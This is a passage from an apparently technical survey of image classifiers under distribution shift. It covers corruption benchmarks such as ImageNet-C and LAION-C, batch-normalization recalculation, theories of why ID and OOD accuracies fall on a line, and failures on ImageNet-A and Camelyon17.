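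Results on the new set still depend heavily on which corruptions it includes. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, two of its ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard augmentation. We calculate that DeepAugment with AugMix would keep an improvement of 7.6 points without those two, but its gains are also uneven. It reduces the error by 31 points on noise with a single spatial frequency and by about two points on inverse sparkles.

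The 15 corruptions are varied enough to show that some of an improvement is general, but not how much of it. Mintun and colleagues compare the corruption types to the examples in a dataset. Fifteen examples would be a tiny dataset, and a method tuned on them would need separate examples for the final test. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C don't work well as that test, because they look too much like the other 15.

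### From corruptions to unaltered images

All the changes so far are synthetic. To test whether the gains extend to natural shifts, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness to corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, using the models that had a robustness intervention or extra training data. The correlation was weak, at 0.24 (R² = 0.06).

The correlation is low partly because even the best of the accurate models gained only about two points on ImageNetV2, and measurement error alone can hide a relation when differences are this small. Still, a developer who chose a model for its robustness to corruptions would have seen almost no benefit on ImageNetV2.

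An average over many corruptions could also hide one that predicts robustness well. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur predicted robustness to newly collected datasets better than most other corruptions did. But training models on either corruption gave them little effective robustness on those datasets.

ImageNet-R is the main counterexample. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collection instructions excluded paintings and drawings, so networks trained only on ImageNet have seen few. Taori and colleagues calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its error was 10.7 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's, so its relative robustness was also clearly positive.

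The same methods helped much less with photographs of shopfronts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business in Google Street View images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on images from France.

| Test images | Standard ResNet-50, error (%) | AugMix, error (%) | DeepAugment, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
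| ImageNet-R, same classes | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| North American shopfronts | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| French shopfronts | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

Both methods changed the error on French shopfronts by about as much as on North American ones. On photographs of clothing, they improved results under changes of size, viewpoint and zoom by about as much as their gains on ordinary test images would suggest.

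Hendrycks and colleagues present ImageNet-R as evidence against Taori and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic robustness rarely transfers to natural shifts. The two groups largely agree about the results and disagree mostly about which shifts should count as typical. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains transfer to natural changes that resemble the augmentations used in training, which would explain both sets of findings. DeepAugment alters textures, and the paintings and embroidery in ImageNet-R also differ from photographs in texture. But altering textures does little to imitate the differences in architecture and signs between a French pharmacy and an American one. The explanation is plausible, but Mintun and colleagues did not measure how closely the augmentations resemble any natural shift.

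### A better score with the same weights

A network's mCE can also fall a long way without any new training. Most networks of ResNet-50's generation use batch normalization, which standardises each internal feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a measure of spread. After training, the mean and spread stay fixed at their estimates from the training images. If every test image is foggy, the internal features have different means and spreads, so the later layers receive inputs on a different scale than in training.

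Schneider and colleagues recalculated these statistics from the corrupted images, without using any labels. When only a few images are available, their statistics are unreliable, so the method combines them with the old ones:

mean used = [ N / (N + n) ] × training mean + [ n / (N + n) ] × mean over the new images

Here n is the number of new images, and N determines how much weight the training statistics keep. With N = 16, a single new image has a weight of 1/17. The same formula gives the variance. All the images in a test group had the same corruption at the same severity.

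| Training of ResNet-50 | mCE, training statistics | mCE, statistics from 8 images | mCE, statistics from thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Even one image brought the standard network's mCE down to 71.4. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found the same effect in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

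With recalculated statistics, the standard network has an mCE of 62.2, which is better than the 65.3 of a network trained with AugMix but without recalculated statistics. The standard network's weights have not changed, so it has learned nothing new about recognising objects. Schneider and colleagues infer that the features it relies on are often still present in the corrupted images. A large part of the original mCE therefore came from a mismatch of scale inside the network, which is easy to correct once a few corrupted images are available.

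This improvement does not extend to every other kind of change. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, recalculation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because a single set of statistics could no longer correct for one shared change. Recalculation did not improve accuracy on ImageNetV2, and it reduced the error on ImageNet-R by about four points. The error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

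An mCE therefore depends on both the network and the information available to it at test time. The usual protocol, which treats each image separately, suits an app that receives unrelated photographs from many users. The recalculated score is more relevant to a factory camera with dust on its lens, since thousands of consecutive images will have the same defect. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. Comparing one network's recalculated score with another's ordinary score would mix up the effect of the protocol with a difference between the networks.

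Networks trained on far more images gained little or nothing from recalculation. One ResNeXt-101, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, went from an mCE of 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. The same design trained only on ImageNet improved by ten points. One possible reason is that the Instagram images already included many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. If so, the corruptions in ImageNet-C were not new to these networks.

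### Distortions that are rare on the web

Fanfei Li, Thomas Klein and colleagues make this argument about web images in general in *LAION-C*, which introduces a benchmark of the same name. People upload photographs that are out of focus, grainy, taken in fog or saved as low-quality JPEG files, so a dataset gathered from the web with little filtering, such as LAION, includes them. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, they easily found images that looked similar. A CLIP model that does well on ImageNet-C may be handling familiar kinds of image, so its score cannot show how it would respond to unfamiliar ones.

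The new benchmark has six distortions that Li and colleagues expected to be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace square tiles |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured line segments replace the original detail |
| Glitched | Strips move sideways and the colour channels separate |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker |
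| Geometric shapes | Hundreds of overlapping circles, squares and stars cover the image |
| Stickers | Many small patches from other photographs cover the image |

The test applies each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, which makes 131,040 test images. The classifier chooses among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test.

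To check that the distortions were less familiar, Li and colleagues compared the features that a CLIP network extracts from different image collections. On a standard measure of distance between two sets of features, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. Models also found LAION-C much harder. This evidence supports the claim that LAION-C's images are less typical of the web than blurred or compressed ones, but it doesn't prove that the distortions are new to the models. A test can be hard because it destroys information, and photo mosaics and glitch art do exist online.

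The distorted images still contain enough information for a classifier to learn from. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. This also shows how much training on the test distortions can raise a score.

For the comparison with people, 19 participants each viewed 600 distorted images in a dark room, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer pretrained on about 30 million images, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model, since replaced by newer ones. Random guessing would give about 6% accuracy.

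| Distortion | ResNet-50 (%) | EVA-G (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Average person (%) | Best person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
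| Average | 19.9 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA-G has a higher average than the best people, but the advantage comes mainly from the last three distortions. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" column combines results from different people. People might do better with more viewing time or practice.

Model rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C are similar but not identical. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.66, which means that about five in six pairs of models were in the same order on both. An ImageNet-C score therefore still gives a good deal of information about accuracy on LAION-C's stranger distortions, although Li and colleagues stress the disagreement. Excluding the weaker models also narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers τ.

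Ordinary ImageNet accuracy also predicts LAION-C scores fairly well. Li and colleagues list both for 16 classifiers. We calculate an R² of 0.90 for a straight line through these points, with each extra point of ImageNet accuracy going with about 3.7 extra points on LAION-C. So the linear trend holds on the new benchmark too, at least for models scoring between 77% and 90% on ImageNet. The line's predictions are typically off by five or six points, though, and models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can differ by more than that. Two medium-sized vision transformers score 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. The weaker one was first trained on about two billion LAION images and the stronger one on ImageNet's full set of classes. The weaker one also divides images into larger patches, so the difference may have little to do with the training data.

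### Right answers for different reasons

At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still classify it correctly. Li and colleagues think these models use what remains of the background. Doing so raises the score, but a model that identifies a boat by the water around it may fail when the boat is on a trailer.

To compare models with people more closely, they measured error consistency, which is the extent to which two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

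κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that a person and a model are each right on 60% of the images. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. κ is 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 when their errors are unrelated. In the LAION-C experiment, no model's κ with people was much above 0.4, even among models at least as accurate as people.

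How closely a model's errors match people's also depends on how hard the images are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual severity levels are a poor measure of difficulty, because level 3 of one distortion may make images much harder to recognize than level 3 of another. In their view, dividing by AlexNet's error, as mCE does, only replaces one arbitrary scale with another. They instead measured how far each distortion lowered people's accuracy, in units of the normal variation on undistorted images. They used data from an existing experiment in which four people judged the images for each distortion and strength.

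The distortions fell into four groups by difficulty. In the hardest group people were only guessing, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison of models. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks such as ResNet made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, the order reversed, and under heavy blur the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on images with text, such as CLIP, were relatively close to people in both ranges, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

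A model can be reliable without making human-like errors. The reversal is still a problem for conclusions drawn from an average over severities, because two types of network with similar averages may behave differently on moderately and severely distorted images. Xu and colleagues compared error patterns, not robustness scores, so their study does not show how often such differences would change an ImageNet-C ranking.

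### What ImageNet-C is still good for

ImageNet-C remains useful for testing changes that resemble its corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. A developer who expects blurred photographs therefore has some reason to trust the benchmark's blur scores. There is less evidence for the other groups of corruptions, because the study had no matching set of photographs with real snow or sensor noise.

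Corruptions that are common on the web can also lower accuracy. In 2026, Hongbin Liu and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2 models on nine of the ImageNet-C corruption types in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They used CLIP zero-shot and trained a single-layer classifier on DINOv2's features. Defocus blur lowered ImageNet accuracy by 8.3 points for CLIP and 4.4 points for DINOv2, while contrast changes lowered it by only 1.1 and 0.2 points. On photographs of food, frost lowered accuracy by 12.7 and 9.1 points. These figures cannot show which kind of pretraining is more robust, because the two models also differ in size and in how they were used to classify images.

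Liu and colleagues also measured how much the corruptions changed each model's internal representation of an image. Larger DINOv2 models were less affected than smaller ones, but larger CLIP models were generally more affected than smaller ones. A team that replaces a model with a larger version could use ImageNet-C to check whether the new version handles noise or blur worse than the old one.

ImageNet-C serves its original purpose best with networks trained only on ImageNet, because most of its corruptions are still unusual for them. A low mCE is weaker evidence of general robustness if the training images resembled the test corruptions or if the model was trained on web data. A high mCE is informative in either case, because it shows that the model handles common kinds of image damage badly. For a new augmentation method, the errors on individual corruptions and a second test on dissimilar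 corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C-bar, would show whether the gain extends beyond the changes the method imitates.

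## Why accuracies would fall on a line

On ImageNetV2 and many other test sets, classifiers with the same ID accuracy usually have similar accuracy after the shift. Yet they could be right about quite different images, in which case a shift could hurt one far more than another. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the similarity, each with its own assumptions about the shift, the classifiers or both. So far, none lets a developer predict whether accuracies will fall on a line under a new shift.

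### What distance bounds allow

The older bounds on the difference between the two accuracies have this form:

| ID accuracy − OOD accuracy | ≤ distance between D and D′

One such distance is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one event. "The classifier is right" is an event, so the classifier's accuracy can't differ between D and D′ by more than the total variation. Ben-David and colleagues developed a distance that depends on the classifiers being considered, but their bound works the same way.

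AlexNet lost 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, so any bound on the difference between ID and OOD accuracy that covers AlexNet must be at least 12.5 points. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, such a bound allows any OOD accuracy from 67.5% to 92.5%, while the fitted line predicts 68.6%. Widely scattered points could also fit inside this band, so the bound doesn't imply that accuracies fall on a line. The band is also centred on the diagonal, where ID and OOD accuracy are equal, but the measured line is well below the diagonal.

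The bound is loose because it has to cover every classifier, including one that makes all its mistakes on the kind of image that becomes more common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that low error on the training distribution implies low error on another distribution only if the two are related. An explanation of the line has to specify that relation.

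### Skill and difficulty

In 2018, Recht and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be a mixture of easy and hard images, and that the new test set might contain them in different proportions. This can make accuracies fall on a straight line, but only on ordinary axes, and real results are closer to a straight line on the probit scale.

Their 2019 version gives a line on the probit scale. Every image has a difficulty t, and every classifier has a skill k. The probability that the classifier labels the image correctly is Φ(k − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, averaging over the images gives

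accuracy = Φ( (k − m) / √(s² + 1) )

Now take an old test set with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and a new one with m₂ and s₂. Solving the first equation for k and substituting it into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = [ √(s₁² + 1) / √(s₂² + 1) ] × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₂² + 1)

If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, the slope is 1 and every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. This is roughly what happened on CIFAR-10.1.

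Recht and colleagues warned against taking this explanation as the true one. It assumes that the same images are difficult for all classifiers and that classifiers differ only in one number, so it is unsurprising that one accuracy determines the other. Miller and colleagues add that it is unclear what difficulty corresponds to in real images.

### Two classes and a random shift

Miller and colleagues instead derive the line from a concrete description of the data. Two equally common classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1. An image is a list x of d numbers, made by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the class mean, which is μ for one class and −μ for the other.

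A linear classifier has a list of weights, w. It multiplies each number in x by the matching weight, adds up the products to get w·x, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. It is therefore right whenever y × (w·x) is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖σ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so

ID accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (‖w‖σ) )

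The shift does three things. It multiplies the class mean by a, multiplies the noise by c, and moves the mean a distance b in a random direction r, where r has length 1:

μ′ = aμ + br and σ′ = cσ

Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy and taking probits gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + [ b/(cσ) ] × (w·r)/‖w‖

Without the last term, this would be a straight line with slope a/c for every linear classifier. The last term depends on (w·r)/‖w‖, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. The cosine can easily be large in two dimensions, but in many dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to w. The squares of the d entries of r add up to 1, so each entry is typically about 1/√d in size, and so is the cosine. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.003 in 100,000.

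Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. If w does not depend on r, then with probability at least 1 − p,

| Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) | ≤ [ b/(cσ) ] × √( 2 ln(2/p) / d )

The condition holds for any classifier that has learned only from ID data, because those data carry no information about r.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 dimensions, a = 0.7, b = 0.5, c = 1 and σ of about 0.032. For a single classifier and p = 5%, the limit on the right-hand side is 0.14. Covering 3,000 classifiers at once requires dividing p by 3,000, which raises the limit only to 0.24. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the limit for a single classifier would be 0.77, which is too loose to be very useful.

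If the slope is 0.7 and we ignore the random term, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy (a probit of 1.645) has an OOD probit of 0.7 × 1.645 ≈ 1.151, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. With the random term included, one classifier in the simulation is guaranteed an OOD accuracy between about 84.5% and 90%.

The predicted line always passes through 50% on both axes, but the measured lines don't have to. On CIFAR-10.1, the best network's probit accuracy is 79% of its value on the original test set, while the figure for random features is 58%, so no line through that point fits both. This may be partly because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The Gaussian model explains why many different classifiers can fall on the same line, but it doesn't correctly predict where the measured lines are.

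### A classifier that flips coins

Even if the data were exactly as described, some classifiers would miss the line. Take the classifier with accuracies of 95% and 87.5%, and build a new one that uses its answer half of the time and flips a coin between the two classes otherwise. The coin is right 50% of the time on any data, so

ID accuracy = ½ × 95% + ½ × 50% = 72.5%

OOD accuracy = ½ × 87.5% + ½ × 50% = 68.75%

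The line with slope 0.7 predicts 66.2% for an ID accuracy of 72.5%, so the new classifier has an effective robustness of about 2.5 points. With a slope above 1, the same method would put it below the line.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the mixture isn't a linear classifier. But it means that the line depends on which classifiers people actually build, as well as on the two distributions.

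### When the line should break

A useful feature of the Gaussian model is that changing its assumptions shows when the line should fail.

If someone chooses the shift after seeing the classifier, the direction r can point directly opposite to the weights, making the cosine −1 however many dimensions there are. In a simulation, Miller and colleagues aimed a shift at one classifier in this way but made it only 0.03 times as long as the random one. With their settings, this shift lowers the classifier's probit by 0.47, more than nine times the typical effect of the random shift. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy would score about 75% on the shifted data instead of 87.5%.

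Networks with similar ID accuracy can also have very different accuracies on real images with adversarial perturbations. At a common attack strength, CIFAR-10 networks with standard training get between 0% and 10% of the perturbed images right. By 2021, adversarial training had produced networks that got about 65% right and were still 91% accurate on clean images.

The line should also move if the training data contain information about the shift, because w then depends on r. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a related distribution to the training data of their simulated classifiers. This improved OOD accuracy but made ID accuracy worse. The classifiers trained with each amount of extra data seemed to form their own line, although the theorem no longer guarantees one. Similarly, some pretrained networks lie on a separate line above the usual one. More images of the same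 kind as the original training data add no information about r, which fits the finding that they only move a network along the line.

The last way to break the line is to change the shape of the noise, which we can describe with a covariance matrix. This is a table of how much each number in x varies and how much each pair varies together. Let Σ be the covariance of the original noise and Σ′ that of the shifted noise. With the class mean unchanged, the two probits are

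ID: w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) and OOD: w·μ / √(wᵀΣ′w)

Here wᵀΣw is the variance of the noise in the classifier's total. If Σ′ is a multiple of Σ, the ratio of the two probits is the same for every classifier, so the probits fall on a line. But if the original noise is uneven and the shift adds an equal amount in every direction, the shift should most hurt classifiers that rely on the directions with little noise.

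In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, the noise had a variance of 0.5 in 490 directions and 0.005 in ten others, and the shift added 0.125 to the variance in every direction. Two classifiers could both be 95% accurate before the shift, even if one relied on the 490 noisier directions and the other on the ten less noisy ones.

| | Relies on noisy directions | Relies on quiet directions |
|---|---|---|
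| Noise variance before the shift | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Noise variance after the shift | 0.625 | 0.130 |
| Probit before the shift | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| Probit after the shift | 1.47 | 0.32 |
| OOD accuracy (%) | 93 | 63 |

ID accuracy can't be used to choose among these classifiers, but how they are trained can affect their OOD accuracy. In the simulation, the classifiers with good OOD accuracy were those trained with a stronger penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which limits how much the added noise can affect the classifier's total.

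This suggested an experiment on real images. Isotropic Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel and has the same variance at each one, is one of the corruptions with no clear line on CIFAR-10-C. Miller and colleagues compared it with noise of a similar magnitude that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so this matched noise is blotchy instead of grainy. Across the same networks, the R² was 0.44 with the isotropic noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

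This is the best evidence for the Gaussian model, because the model led to a new and correct prediction about real networks. But it is only one comparison, and grain and blotches differ in more than their covariance. It also doesn't explain why simulated fog leaves CIFAR-10 networks close to a line, or why many corruptions give straighter plots on ImageNet-C. Miller and colleagues say that their model can't predict which real shifts will have a line. Other departures from a line need other explanations. For example, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) connects noisy training labels to negative correlations.

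### From linear classifiers to real networks

Theorem 1 covers only linear classifiers, and the networks on the plots of real data are not linear. When Miller and colleagues ran nearest neighbours and random forests on their simulated data, these nonlinear methods also fell on the line. This is possibly because the boundaries they draw between the classes are nearly flat on such simple data, though nearly flat boundaries are less plausible for photographs.

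A better reason may be that a deep network usually ends in a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs them. In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) studied how often pairs of classifiers give the same answer, and when this agreement follows the same line as accuracy. Their conclusions about linear classifiers also described deep networks on CIFAR-10-C well, provided that the researchers measured the shift in the features that enter the last layer. If a corruption mostly rescales those features, Theorem 1 could apply to them even though it doesn't apply to the pixels. Baek and colleagues also note that a shift that only rescales the class mean and the noise puts every linear classifier exactly on the line, even in few dimensions.

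Theorem 1 can't explain why a ResNet and a random-features classifier are on the same line, because each network has its own features. The same fog might shrink the distance between the class means by 30% in one network and by 10% in another, which would put them on lines with different slopes.

Part of the answer may be that training produces only certain kinds of classifier. Baek and colleagues describe a partly trained linear classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier, w*, and a random direction e:

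w = g × w* + h × e, with g² + h² = 1

Training raises g from 0 towards 1. In simulations, such mixtures gave the same trends as classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method. Each classifier's quality then depends mainly on g, much as it depended on skill in Recht and colleagues' version, but here the dependence has an explanation. LeJeune and colleagues reached a similar description in 2024 and proved that regularised training leads to it under certain assumptions about the data.

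Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved a linear relation for a model closer to a neural network. The model has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance but not how the correct output depends on them. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) describes such models as some of the simplest that capture behaviour seen in deep networks.

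Tripuraneni and colleagues let the number of training examples, input values and hidden units all grow in proportion, and compared models with different numbers of hidden units. Among models with more hidden units than training examples, OOD error is an exact linear function of ID error in the limit of no regularisation. The relation holds approximately with some regularisation, but clearly fails for models with fewer hidden units than training examples.

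This result is compatible with the claim that a change of covariance breaks the line, because Tripuraneni and colleagues' models differ only in size, while the two classifiers in the table above rely on different directions. One family of models can stay on a line under a shift that scatters a broader collection. The theorem also isn't directly about accuracy, since it defines error as the average squared difference between the output and the correct value. And it can't explain why nearest neighbours, which has no hidden units, often follows the same line as deep networks.

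### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) avoid this problem by making no assumptions about how classifiers work. They start from an earlier observation that ImageNet classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same images. For a typical pair, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent.

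They assume two things. The first is that a more accurate classifier gets nearly everything right that a less accurate one does. For every pair of classifiers f and g, where f is no more accurate than g on D,

P( f is right and g is wrong ) ≤ ζ

where ζ is a small number. They call the probability on the left the dominance probability.

The other assumption limits the size of the shift. Any three classifiers divide the images into eight groups, according to which of the three are right. Leave out the group that all three get right and the group that all three get wrong, since a change in either moves all three accuracies equally. For each of the other six groups, let P be its probability under D and P′ its probability under D′. Then D and D′ are close enough if, for every three classifiers and every such group,

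(1 − δ₁) × P − ν₁ ≤ P′ ≤ (1 + δ₂) × P + ν₂

where δ₁, δ₂, ν₁ and ν₂ are also small. D and D′ may still be far apart in total variation, because only these groups matter.

To see why this produces a line, suppose that ζ is 0 and that three classifiers have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second is then right on everything that the first gets right, plus another 10% of the images, and the third adds a further 10%. If the shift lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 50% and increases each of the two extra groups from 10% to 12% of the images, the OOD accuracies are 50%, 62% and 74%, which are exactly on a line. The limit on the shift rules out a case where the first extra group grows to 40% and the other vanishes, which would give accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90% and put the middle classifier 20 points above the line through the other two.

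When ζ is 0, Mania and Sra prove that the middle classifier's distance from that line is at most

(δ₁ + δ₂) × (A₃ − A₂)(A₂ − A₁) / (A₃ − A₁)

plus a small amount that depends on ν₁ and ν₂. Here A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the three ID accuracies in increasing order. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, they measured δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. With accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the limit is then 5.5 points.

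A small shift isn't enough on its own to make accuracies fall on a line. Mania and Sra constructed three classifiers with the same ID accuracies but independent errors, and a shift within the limits measured for ImageNetV2. The OOD accuracies were 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle classifier 16.3 points below the line through the other two.

Real classifiers come much closer to the first assumption than the coin-flipping classifier does. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, every dominance probability was below 9%, and 76% of the probabilities were below 5%. The coin-flipping classifier gets at least a quarter of all images wrong because of its coin, whether they are easy or hard. Compared with a weaker, ordinary classifier that is 70% accurate, it would be wrong where the weaker one was right on at least 17.5% of all images.

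However, the guarantee is looser than the real results. With ζ = 5% and the same three accuracies, Mania and Sra calculated that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three classifiers. The 66 real classifiers are within 4.4 points of a single line on ordinary axes, but within one point on probit axes. So shared mistakes can explain why the points are roughly on a line, but not why they fit the probit scale so well. Mania and Sra suspect that this may be partly luck, since two straight segments on ordinary axes fit almost equally well (an R² of 0.997 against 0.998). On CIFAR-10.1, they needed a δ₂ of 1.7 to cover all the groups. The guarantee is then very weak, but the real points are still close to a line.

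Checking the limit on the shift also requires labelled images from D′, and anyone who has those can measure the accuracies directly. The assumptions are therefore more useful for understanding why accuracies fall on a line than for predicting whether they will.

They also leave unexplained why classifiers make the same mistakes. Mania and Sra don't know whether the cause is the training data, the kinds of classifier that people use, or something else. The experiments on CLIP suggest that the training data matter a great deal. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP can rise above the line because its mistakes differ from those of earlier networks, but they left this for others to test.

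## Shifts on which ID accuracy predicts poorly or in reverse

When models' OOD accuracy is plotted against their ID accuracy, the points follow a curve rather than a straight line on some test sets and scatter on others. In a few experiments, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy still works when the curve bends upwards, is unreliable when the points scatter, and selects a model with poor OOD accuracy when the trend is downward.

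### A test set that one network failed

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. Hendrycks and others, who introduced it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), collected labelled photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50s on them. They removed an image if either network labelled it correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), this left 7,500 images in 200 ImageNet classes.

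DenseNet-121 is nearly as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. The 2021 version of *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that it gets about 2% of ImageNet-A right, a drop of roughly 90 points.

Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. Because the points formed a bent line, the researchers fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate for random guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each extra point on ordinary images went with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

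The selection of images could produce a bend like this on its own. Suppose that a ResNet-50 classifies 92% of ordinary images correctly and we keep only the other 8%. Suppose also that a more accurate network correctly classifies every image that a less accurate one does, as in the simplest version of Mania and Sra's explanation. Every network weaker than the ResNet-50 then scores zero on the images we kept. A network with 93% accuracy classifies one more image in every hundred correctly, which is one of the eight we kept, so it scores 12.5%. ImageNet-A contains new photographs, so its slope need not match this figure, but the same selection effect probably makes it steep.

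A very low score on such a test therefore doesn't mean the images will stay hard for long. Taori and colleagues point to Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning about text, whose creators also filtered it against existing models. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new language model called BERT scored 86%.

### Tumour detection at a new hospital

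On other shifts, ID accuracy and accuracy on the changed images don't follow a clear line, straight or bent. One example is Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, where the change in covariance may explain the lack of a trend. Camelyon17 is more worrying because a medical system would face this kind of shift in practice, and nobody chose the images to fool a model.

The dataset consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes. A model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains breast cancer that has spread to the node. The version Miller and colleagues used has 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The OOD test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital, where the staining and imaging differ. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

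Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks and random-features classifiers from scratch with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Among models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals (ID), accuracy at the new hospital (OOD) ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. A straight-line fit of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy had an R² of 0.40.

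To look for a cause, they changed the training in several ways:

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopping early, based on ID validation data | | 0.77 |
| Stopping early, based on OOD validation data | | 0.46 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes to the training images | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs of each model hardly changed R², so random variation between runs cannot be the main cause of the weak correlation. Pretrained networks had followed a separate, tighter linear trend on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, but their OOD accuracy still varied enormously on Camelyon17.

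The colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals, are more informative because they raised average OOD accuracy as well as R². Many of the failing models had probably relied on colours typical of the training hospitals. But large differences between single runs remained. All the models trained with colour changes also had fairly high ID accuracy, so the R² of 0.95 might not hold for weaker ones.

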